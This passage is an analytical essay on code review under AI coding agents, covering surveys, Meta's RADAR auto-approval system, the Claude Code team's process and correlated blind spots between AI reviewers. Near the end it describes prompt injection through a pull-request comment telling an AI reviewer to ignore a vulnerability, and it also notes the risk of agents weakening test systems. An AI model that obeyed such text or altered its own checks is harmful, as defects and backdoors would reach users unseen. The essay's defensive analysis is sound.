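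Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to large volumes of code by approving it unread, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. If agents produced more and worse drafts, reviewers must have caught a larger share of the defects to keep bug reports flat. Woodruff therefore sees the bottleneck as a control that is working under a heavy load.

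This is encouraging, but firms that pay to analyse their engineering may be better disciplined than most. The study also did not measure outages, and bug reports are a poor guide to them.

Other datasets also show code output growing far more than releases of finished software. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Once developers were using autonomous agents, the estimated effect was a 180% increase in commits but only a 30% increase in releases. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that human bottlenecks later in the process cause this gap. But these totals cannot show how much of the gap is due to review rather than testing or a lack of demand for more releases.

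The analytics company Faros AI reported a larger effect on review in 2025. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. Their average pull request grew by 154%, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly constant size in Chen and Stratton's data. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and heavy users of AI may differ from other teams in ways unrelated to AI.

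### Less careful reading

Average review time can rise while the largest changes get less attention. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that code volume at the business software company Salesforce grew by about 30%, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change would take five hours to read. Reviews took longer every quarter, but the time spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or even fell. They concluded that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with those changes.

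Salesforce responded with a system that groups related edits, so a reviewer can see a change to the database next to the screen that depends on it. The system also retrieves the original task and records of past defects, and flags possible vulnerabilities. The company says early use showed the approach could scale, but gives no figures on whether reviewers now catch more problems.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed developers at a large multinational software company. The paper does not name the company, but it is presumably Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed more than almost anyone else in two large codebases. They then emailed a survey to 28,130 randomly chosen developers in the summer of 2026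 and used 2,590 responses.

The table shows how many respondents had each experience in at least half of cases, and how many said it had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began.

| Reviewer's experience | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
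| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions of changes have improved, presumably because agents write them, but more reviewers are encountering authors who can't explain the code. One interviewee said authors are in a rush and "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written repair that fixed the reported problem, but the team noticed only after merging it that it would have broken the way people nearly always view their email.

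Keeping up has also become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. More than half said review drained them mentally more than before, and a similar share said they had less patience for it.

Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose. This could be an improvement if AI tools now catch the small mistakes, as some interviewees said they do. Other interviewees had made the shift because they no longer had time to read everything. The survey answers can't show which reason applies, and subtle errors in individual lines will be easier to miss in either case.

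Reviewers used to save time by reading a reliable colleague's code less closely, but that makes little sense if they don't know how much of the code the colleague wrote or read. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's. Review then depends less on the author's reputation, as the argument for organizational controls requires, but it takes more time.

The interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept coming back and that authors ignored their comments, whereas survey respondents said both problems had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads may meet these problems more often. Some interviewees also worked on old code, where agents tend to copy outdated patterns. A company that looks only at the average reviewer could therefore miss the people closest to giving up.

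The study is limited because it covers one company, only 9% of the people contacted responded, and the comparisons rely on memory. It also measures how reviewers feel about their work rather than how many defects they miss.

A smaller survey from outside that company had similar results. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 38% said review had slowed since their organizations adopted AI, and 25% said it had sped up.

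In the same survey, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. But 58% said they understood the purpose of the code without understanding every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if people believe human reviewers cannot cope, but the answers broadly agree with those Newman and colleagues collected without such a sponsor.

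### AI tools that help reviewers

An obvious remedy is to give reviewers AI tools too. Almost everyone Newman and colleagues surveyed had some experience of this, and 82% had personally used AI for reviewing, mostly to understand a change or to discuss possible comments. Most said AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

But Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not, probably because overloaded reviewers are more inclined to try it. One interviewee tried it after realizing that reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

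Under the queue formula, faster reviews don't shorten the wait if arrivals rise by the same amount. If AI lets the shop's reviewers handle 60 changes a day instead of 50, but arrivals rise from 49 to 59, the average time is still one day. AI comments also create work. More than half of the respondents said that, at least half the time, the comments missed important issues or were too long or complex, and 28% said they were often hard or slow to verify. Chen and Stratton's results fit this pattern. Approval still took much longer, although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools by the November version.

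The respondents' favourite remedy was to have authors review their own changes first, either by hand or with an AI tool. In the formula, this reduces the share of changes that reviewers send back. Of 14 remedies that did not depend on AI reviewers, 27% of respondents placed self-review among the two most helpful, and 26% placed explaining the author's intention there. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the remedies reduced defects or delays. Still, self-review takes little effort to try, and it gives authors a reason to read what their agents wrote. It can't replace a second person's review, because an AI reviewer that the author instructs may repeat the author's misunderstandings.

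### Changes that nobody reviews

Reviewers under pressure may approve changes as a formality. Some interviewees said this was common, though approval records would not show it.

There is less evidence that changes now bypass reviewers altogether. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 15% of respondents said changes they wanted to review were often merged before they could do so. Similar numbers said this had become more common and less common. At companies that require an approval for every merge, careless approval is probably a more common failure than bypassing reviewers.

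Some organizations deliberately leave out the human reviewer. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized company where managers ordered twice the output, which doubled the review load, and AI review largely replaced human review.

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. This rule resembles a licensing board's power to restrict a careless practitioner, though it applies only inside one company. It also makes the need for human review depend partly on who wrote the change.

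### When the reviewers are volunteers

A company can move people from coding to reviewing, but a volunteer project can't require its maintainers to work more hours. Lasse Collin was already struggling to maintain xz in his spare time in 2022, before agents could write much code. An outsider with an agent can now produce a plausible pull request in minutes, while the maintainer still has to work out whether it is any good.

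*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers decide which AI-written pull requests deserve their time. It reports that about half of its 239 respondents had reviewed more than 40 such pull requests. The respondents appear to be the same people who answered questions about trust for *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

The respondents did not reject changes just because an AI had written them. They wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, and evidence beyond passing the automated tests. They also wanted someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. A correct change that lacks these can still take a lot of work to review, because the reviewer has to supply them. Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt".

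When judging newcomers, respondents cared more about how the person took part in the current review than about the reputation on their profile. That seems sensible after the xz backdoor. But an agent can answer questions politely and promptly on a newcomer's behalf, so taking part is no longer strong evidence that the newcomer understands the change. Respondents were also saying what they would do in imagined cases, not reporting what they had done.

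Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Afroz and others that combined the histories of 294 open-source projects with interviews and a survey. It estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors' changes was about 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. Some of the unmerged changes were presumably poor, but others may have been good work that tired maintainers no longer had the patience to examine.

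### Limiting what comes in

Projects can also reduce the number of changes they accept. A common first step is a written policy. Hora and Robbes, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that 118 of 1,000 leading GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions. Most of the policies allowed such contributions, but 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. A policy discourages careless submissions only if people follow it, and kernel developers had little success with their disclosure rule.

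Other projects refuse changes before anyone reads them. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher, gives the example of Pi, an open-source coding agent. The project automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and it sometimes takes breaks from open-source work, which Ronacher calls "OSS vacations". He argues that when one stage of a process becomes much faster, the later stages can keep up only if less work enters the process.

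A project that stops reviewing strangers' contributions loses little work at first. Rahman and colleagues cite older research in which casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. Later, however, the project has trouble finding its next maintainers. The ban on AI-generated patches in the kernel's staging area is one attempt to avoid losing those future maintainers.

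A list of trusted contributors also contradicts the premise that whether a change is accepted should not depend on who wrote it. Such a list would have stopped Jia Tan's first patch, but not the backdoor, because the project trusted Jia Tan by then.

A limit on the number of changes applies to all authors equally. Suppose the shop has ten developers and lets each submit four changes a day, whether they or their agents wrote them. Reviewers then get at most 40 changes a day, so reviews stay quick, and each developer has to decide which of an agent's changes are worth a colleague's time. Gill told Kerner that product managers used to make that choice before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive.

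The shop would also need to limit the size of each change, or developers would bundle several changes into one. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks very large or complex changes, and 11% named it among the two most helpful remedies. A quota also has drawbacks, because unsubmitted work gets out of date as colleagues change the code around it, and an urgent security fix should not have to wait until tomorrow. Limits are also hard to keep when managers reward output. One interviewee said performance reviews might value a target such as merging three pull requests a week.

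### How Honeycomb kept human approval

Honeycomb has more than doubled its merges on its busiest days without letting AI approve any of them. These merges include changes from an agent that takes a task from a person and then works without direction until people review the result. The agent accounted for 70 merges in four weeks of June 2026, or 8.4% of the total.

Honeycomb's experience supports keeping human approval more than it supports claims of stability, since incidents nearly tripled. But its review load was modest compared with the largest companies'. About 70 engineers had written code with AI by the summer, so 74 merges on a peak day meant roughly one review each. At ten minutes a change, reviewing them all would take the team a little over 12 hours in total. The peaks fell on Wednesdays, when the company holds no meetings, and Honeycomb puts the average across all calendar days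 at about half the peak.

Honeycomb was also well prepared, with fast tests and clear ownership of code already in place. In January 2026 it moved people towards new projects, where agents have less old code to misunderstand. The company says that no single factor explains its gains and that other companies should not expect the same result. It cites DX, which measures developer productivity and found that a 65% rise in AI use across about 400 companies came with only about 8% more pull requests.

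The problems go beyond incidents. Honeycomb's codebase doubled in sixteen and a half months, while the previous doubling took nearly three years, so its engineers have much more code to understand. The median engineer merged about 45% more after February 2026, and the most productive engineers increased their output far more. Their colleagues who know the same parts of the code probably had to do much of the extra reviewing. Honeycomb also warns that people may burn out if a company uses all of AI's speed to produce more.

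### The pressure to speed up

According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model predicts that if review continues at its current pace, software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output will rise by 341.4%. A five-year forecast in a field changing this fast is very uncertain, but the gap between the two figures gives managers a strong reason to see human reviewers as an obstacle.

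They may also find it hard to tell improvement from neglect, because time to approval falls both when authors submit smaller, clearer changes and when reviewers stop reading them. Tracking the number of defects that reach customers would help to distinguish the two, but only 22% of the respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organizations do so. More of them, 30%, said their organizations track their AI tools' use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for.

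## Letting machines approve changes

A team that can't find enough reviewers can let software approve some changes. This goes further than giving reviewers AI tools, and Newman and colleagues found no sign that such tools made it easier for reviewers to keep up. If a machine's approval is enough to merge a change, one agent can write the change and another can accept it before anyone at the company has read it. Meta and Anthropic already merge some changes this way, and at least one researcher thinks it should be normal practice.

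### The case against mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that agents should decide on most changes and people on only a few. The paper offers no new data. Its argument has three premises.

The first premise is that agents can serve every purpose of review faster and at lower cost. A human reviewer usually reads the changed lines, but an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of each function. It can enforce a consistent style, search for known types of vulnerability, and write an explanation of each change for colleagues to learn from. As evidence, Monperrus cites agents' scores on SWE-bench, which rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, and studies in which models wrote review comments roughly as good as those of trained people.

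SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair code, so it provides only indirect evidence that the agent can judge someone else's repair. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes they reviewed, though those came from older models. The claim about knowledge is weaker still, because an explanation only teaches people who read it. Monperrus accepts that teams may lose informal conversation, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

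The second premise is that a team can't keep having agents write code and people review all of it. One reason is that reviewers can't keep pace, and the delays Chen and Stratton measured support this. The other is that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance, because the errors are subtle and reviewers approve code that looks right and passes the tests. This second reason seems true of some teams, but probably not all, since bug reports per developer stayed flat at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

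The third premise concerns cost. Monperrus estimates that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for human reviewers to find, but their time costs the same. Monperrus believes that human review of routine changes already costs more than it saves, but gives no figure for the defects that only people catch.

That figure matters a great deal. Human review pays for itself when

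share of changes with a defect only a person would catch × cost of that defect > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs the online shop £10, and one change in 1,000 has a defect that the machines miss and a person would catch. The review is worth paying for if such a defect costs more than £10,000 on average. A misplaced button costs far less, but a fault in the payment code could easily cost more. The third premise is plausible for some changes at a company and false for others, so the argument depends on sorting them correctly.

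Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability", and step in when an agent reports that it is unsure. The exception for regulated code keeps something like the Texas engineer's seal, but few laws require one for software, and Sarbanes-Oxley does not. A change to an accounting system like Horizon might not need a person's approval unless somebody had classed it as high-risk.

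A human reviewer can also object that a change is wrong to make at all, for instance because it collects data users would not expect. Monperrus replies that companies should settle such questions when they set requirements and should monitor the software after release. That is reasonable if someone at those stages can refuse the change. In many companies, though, the developer or the reviewer is the first person outside management to see exactly what the software will do.

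### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

Meta built a large system of this kind, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), because code review was falling behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year, the number of lines in the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

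RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same type of edit throughout a codebase. A codemod may follow fixed rules or use a language model. Others come from RACER, an agent that follows runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code. RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study. The rest come from people. The table gives the main conditions for each source.

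| Source of the change | Risk score it needs | AI review of each change | Conditions on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule codemod | None | No | Meta has approved the codemod |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Usually among the lowest-risk 20% | Yes | Meta has vetted its configuration |
| RACER runbook | Lowest-risk 20%, or 50% for runbooks with a strong record | Yes | A clean 60-day record and a daily limit |
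| Person | Lowest-risk 5% by default | Yes | An eligible role and a place on an on-call rota |

RADAR then excludes some changes whatever their source. People review changes to open-source code, code that falls under Sarbanes-Oxley, and code that needs extra reviews. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents can't alter Meta's test systems, and perhaps weaken them, without human oversight.

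A machine learning model then gives the change a risk score, which predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Groups at Meta can set their own thresholds. One group has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that the score hardly matters, and it relies on the AI review instead.

In the AI review, a language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety or risk. Signs of safety include reformatting, new tests, extra logging and removal of unused code. Signs of risk include logic errors, leaked passwords and major changes to the program's structure. The model must put every part of the change in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

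When an automated change passes, RADAR waits for a set period before merging it. The change then merges unless a person has rejected it, whereas ordinary review requires someone to approve a change first. The delay protects Meta only if people look at the waiting changes, and they may not, since Meta built RADAR because there were too many changes for people to review.

If a change written by a person passes all the checks, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A change that also meets RADAR's stricter criteria needs no human review. The author can still choose to wait for a colleague's review.

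The sorting conflicts with the premise that the verdict on a change should not depend on its author. A person's change normally has to be among the safest 5%, while a trusted runbook's change only has to be among the safest 50%. For a few narrow tasks, RACER therefore has more freedom at Meta than an employee does.

### Why Meta's incident figures are hard to interpret

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, as many as 25,000 in a day, and merged 331,720 of them. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

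RADAR chooses the changes least likely to go wrong, so these figures do not show that machines review more safely than people. Adams and colleagues give an example of the risk score in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, a change in the riskiest 10% is on average 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one in the other 90%, whoever reviews it. RADAR usually accepts a much narrower group than the safest 90%, then excludes any change in which the AI reviewer finds a risk. Removing unused code, for example, would rarely cause an incident even without review.

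Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. For a fairly simple random test, Meta could take changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send half of them to people instead, and compare the incidents in the two groups. Incidents among such changes are rare, so the test would need a very large number of changes, but few companies have more of them than Meta.

Another difficulty is that Meta calculated the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that RADAR did not merge. Some of those presumably merged after a person had read them, and any that never merged could not have caused an incident.

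The study's most direct evidence on safety comes from experts at Meta, who examined the incidents that RADAR-reviewed changes had caused. They apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This suggests that Meta lost little by leaving out human reviewers, at least for changes this simple. But the experts were judging with hindsight, and Adams and colleagues note that developers may fix some faults without recording an incident.

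Meta also relaxed RADAR's risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues describe safety as stable, but they report revert and incident rates only for the whole set of changes, not separately for the periods before and after the threshold changed. A rise in reverts or incidents among the newly eligible changes could be hard to see in the overall rates.

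Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, in which case RADAR cut the time by about 77%. They also report a 35% reduction in the time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review, which is possible. Some reduction is to be expected, because RADAR's changes didn't have to wait for a person and were simpler to begin with.

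### A licence for one type of task

RADAR's rule for runbooks works much like an occupational licence that Meta can revoke. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days, and few of its changes in that time can have been reverted or rejected by people. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes. Meta limits how many changes a runbook can merge each day, and can raise that limit to 2,000 for one with a good record. A runbook that causes an incident no longer qualifies, and Meta can also ban a runbook permanently.

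The rule screens candidates, defines what they may do and removes those that do harm, which are three of the functions of a licence. The approval it gives is much narrower than a Professional Engineer's certificate, because a runbook approved to delete unused code is approved for nothing else. The runbook must also keep qualifying for that approval, whereas Knight and Leveson complained that most states granted engineering licences for life.

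A clean record is good evidence only if it is long enough. A runbook that has merged 100 changes without an incident could still, at 95% confidence, have a true incident rate of about 3%. After 3,000 clean merges, the highest plausible rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a runbook merging 2,000 changes a day would still have about two incidents a day, so the daily limit on merges matters as much as the record.

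The record also belongs to the runbook rather than to the model that follows it. If Meta replaced the model, the runbook might keep its good record even though a quite different model was doing the work. The same problem would arise if an agent held one of Google's readability certificates and its model were replaced. Meta's 60-day window limits the problem, since the old model's results would drop out of the record after 60 days.

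The xz backdoor showed how an attacker can exploit a record of good work. RADAR has some protection against this because an AI still reviews every change from a trusted runbook, even though the runbook gets a looser risk threshold. Fixed-rule codemods skip that review, which makes sense as long as nobody can alter the rules after Meta has approved them.

Meta alone decides whether to grant, relax or withdraw this permission, whereas a state board controls a professional license. RADAR's rule also carries no career penalty, because it applies to runbooks and not to the engineers who write them. An incident might embarrass those engineers, but they can write another runbook the next day.

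### How Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews changes

Anthropic has even more changes for its size. According to its chart of merges in its main codebase, the busiest day was September 9, with 30,401, and the level earlier that month was about 17,000 a day, so the 30,000 a day that the company reports seems to be a peak. Even at 17,000 changes a day, people would need more than 2,800 hours a day to review them at ten minutes each.

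The company has described its review practice most fully for Claude Code, which has a separate codebase. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of that code. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many human approvals and comments each change gets and how long the change waits for a person.

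Most of the checking happens before anyone opens a pull request. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the conversation that produced it. Once the pull request is open, several agents search it for bugs, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. A separate set of agents looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review and failed required checks block the merge. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, adds that an agent commonly fixes what a reviewer has found, so the author may return to a change that has already been corrected once.

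A classifier, a model that sorts changes into categories, then determines whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. After approval, the checks run again on the latest version of the code. Employees get the new version first, behind a feature flag, and customers get it gradually.

Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval can't replace it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the program that updates Claude Code on customers' machines, and the files that control CI. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, described a similar division in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Code owners manually review every change to the core of the product, and one of them must approve any change to the system prompt, the standing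 instructions that Claude Code gives its model. Claude reviews many changes to the outer layers on its own.

Anthropic gives its customers similar advice. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* reserves human review for regulated and critical code, which is close to Monperrus's exception. *Running an AI-native engineering org* puts more weight on expertise and gives the example of a lawyer who judges a legal risk.

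The team took more than six months to reach this point, Wu told Willison. At first, people reviewed everything. When the team found that the AI reviewer was catching all the issues in certain files, it stopped requiring human review of those files. After an incident, the team adds the change responsible to a set of test cases and updates the reviewer to catch it. New models must do well on these cases before they replace old ones. The reviewer therefore has a measured record on known failures, which human reviewers rarely have.

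But "all the issues" can only mean the issues that people or incidents had revealed. Once people stop reading a file, the team can no longer make the comparison that justified leaving it to the machine. The team could keep making that comparison by having people read a small random sample of the changes that Claude approved alone. This would also show what kinds of defect only a person catches, data that Monperrus's argument lacks.

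Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging because the team did not report only on easy changes. But several things changed at once, including the models that wrote the code, so better code may account for some of the improvement. The number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts. The figures also leave out faults that nobody noticed. Anthropic sells AI code review, so it has good reason to publish the experience if it went well.

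One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink, paddo reports. When Anthropic built its new source control system, Claude's critical reviews were very effective but sometimes led it to over-engineer parts of the system for hypothetical problems. Skilled engineers had to steer Claude away from these problems.

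InfoQ reports that the team also says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was probably true of many large products before agents existed, but now, for some changes, there may be no single person who understands even the part that changed.

### Approval as a product setting

Other companies can now buy much of this. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approvals is still in public preview. Every Copilot review states whether Copilot considers the change ready, but that opinion doesn't count as an approval unless an administrator has turned the option on. Administrators can restrict approvals to certain files, so the online shop could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but still require a person to approve changes to payment code. If anyone adds code after Copilot approves a change, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's.

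Anthropic released a more elaborate version, Claude Approvals, in beta in the week of November 24, 2026, as part of a set of agents called Claude Ship, according to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026). A company writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the codebase and where Claude may approve changes. The rules can depend on the number of changed lines, who opened the pull request, or a model's judgment of the risk. Anthropic's older Code Review product posts findings but neither approves nor blocks a change, according to the company's documentation.

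The product reads the policy from the main branch, so an author can't loosen the rules in the same change that needs approval. When several rules apply, it uses the strictest.

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes how a change can merge without independent human review. The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person may not involve anyone else. If the rule requires nobody, a change written by a bot can merge before any person has looked at it. Claude's approval can also count as the one that GitHub requires. A rule that lets Claude approve does not itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the company adds a condition that Code Review passes first.

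An approval of that kind is worth even less than one from a hurried colleague. It at least appears under Claude's own name, so an auditor would not mistake it for a person's approval. That could happen at Bashi AI, where agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account. But an auditor who only counted approvals would still include Claude's in the total.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

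A second reviewer helps by catching what the first one misses, so the value of adding one depends on whether they miss the same things. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of defects, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The table applies this to two reviewers who each miss 20% of defects.

| Relation between their misses | Defects that both miss |
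|---|---|
| Independent (*ρ* = 0) | 4% |
| Partly shared (*ρ* = 0.5) | 12% |
| Identical (*ρ* = 1) | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.5, three times as many defects get through as with independent reviewers. Adding more copies may not help. Suppose the correlation arises because the model always misses the same one defect in nine, and each copy misses 10% of the rest at random. One copy then misses 20% and two copies miss 12%, as in the table. Five copies still miss about 11%, while five independent reviewers would miss 0.03%.

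A mediocre human reviewer may be worth having alongside a good machine. If a person's misses were independent of the model's, the person could miss 60% of all defects and still add as much as a second copy of the model, because 60% of the 20% that the model misses is 12%, the same share that two copies miss. People's misses are not fully independent of the model's, though, since any reviewer is more likely to miss a subtle fault than an obvious one.

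Monperrus recognizes that if models from the same family write and review the code, the reviewer may overlook the vulnerabilities that the writer tends to introduce. Monperrus proposes using several agents, potentially based on different models, requiring them to agree, and adding models specialized in security. Monperrus also wants reviewers that report when they are uncertain.

Records from one developer, paddo, offer some evidence from 2026 that copies of the same model share blind spots. paddo points out that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's published process is Claude. paddo's own setup adds a review by another company's model, such as Codex, Grok or Gemini, and Claude then checks whether each finding is real. Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, 51 of these reviews covered changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug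 that Claude accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read another's files.

The numbers are rough, as paddo says. The Claude reviews ran at only medium effort, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so the extra review also created work. More importantly, the records do not compare a different model with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

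paddo's coding tests partly answer that doubt. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users at four different effort settings, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. Repeating a model's work therefore did little to remove these mistakes, whereas changing the model often did. These tests involved writing code rather than reviewing it, and on one change no model from any company passed. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same public code, so a second supplier reduces the correlation but won't eliminate it.

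An attacker could exploit shared blind spots. A pull request can contain text that manipulates the agent reading it, such as a code comment with an instruction to ignore a vulnerability. Monperrus accepts that no defence fully solves this. Wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, and anyone can test attacks on a publicly sold reviewer. Someone as patient as Jia Tan could keep revising a backdoor until the same product passed it, then submit it once. A human maintainer is harder to practise on, and a project could also make practice harder by not revealing which models review its changes.

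A sensible arrangement for the online shop would be to have a model from a different supplier review its coding agent's code, and to keep a person reviewing payment code. The shop could also test each reviewer on the same set of past defects, as the Claude Code team does with its own reviewer, and count how many both missed. It would then know whether the second reviewer was closer to 4% or to 12%.

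### Who answers for a change that machines approved

The calculation assumes that reviewers work as hard in a group as they do alone. People often do not, because each expects someone else to deal with a problem, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents could do the same if their instructions do not specify which of them must check.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects when working alone but 40% when they know the other is also reviewing, the pair misses 16% even if their errors are fully independent. That is only slightly better than the 20% one reviewer would miss alone.

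The Claude Code team gives each agent a specific job, such as finding bugs or voting on one finding, which should reduce this risk. Someone still has to deal with anything outside those jobs.

People also need to know who is responsible for each change. According to Wang, the Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", so whoever merges a change is responsible for it. The author and the engineer on call watch the change after its release and can turn it off or reverse it. The rule works well when a developer merges an agent's work, because it gives them a reason to check the work even if no colleague will. It is harder to apply when no person merges the change. Wu told Willison in July that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Some of these begin with a standing instruction to fix every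 bug that anyone reports in a channel, so it is possible that nobody asked for the particular change.

A team can deal with this by naming an owner in advance for each part of the codebase, including the parts where only machines approve changes. The owner would not have to read every change, but would answer for the policy that allowed it, review a sample of the changes machines accepted, and have the authority to require human approval again.
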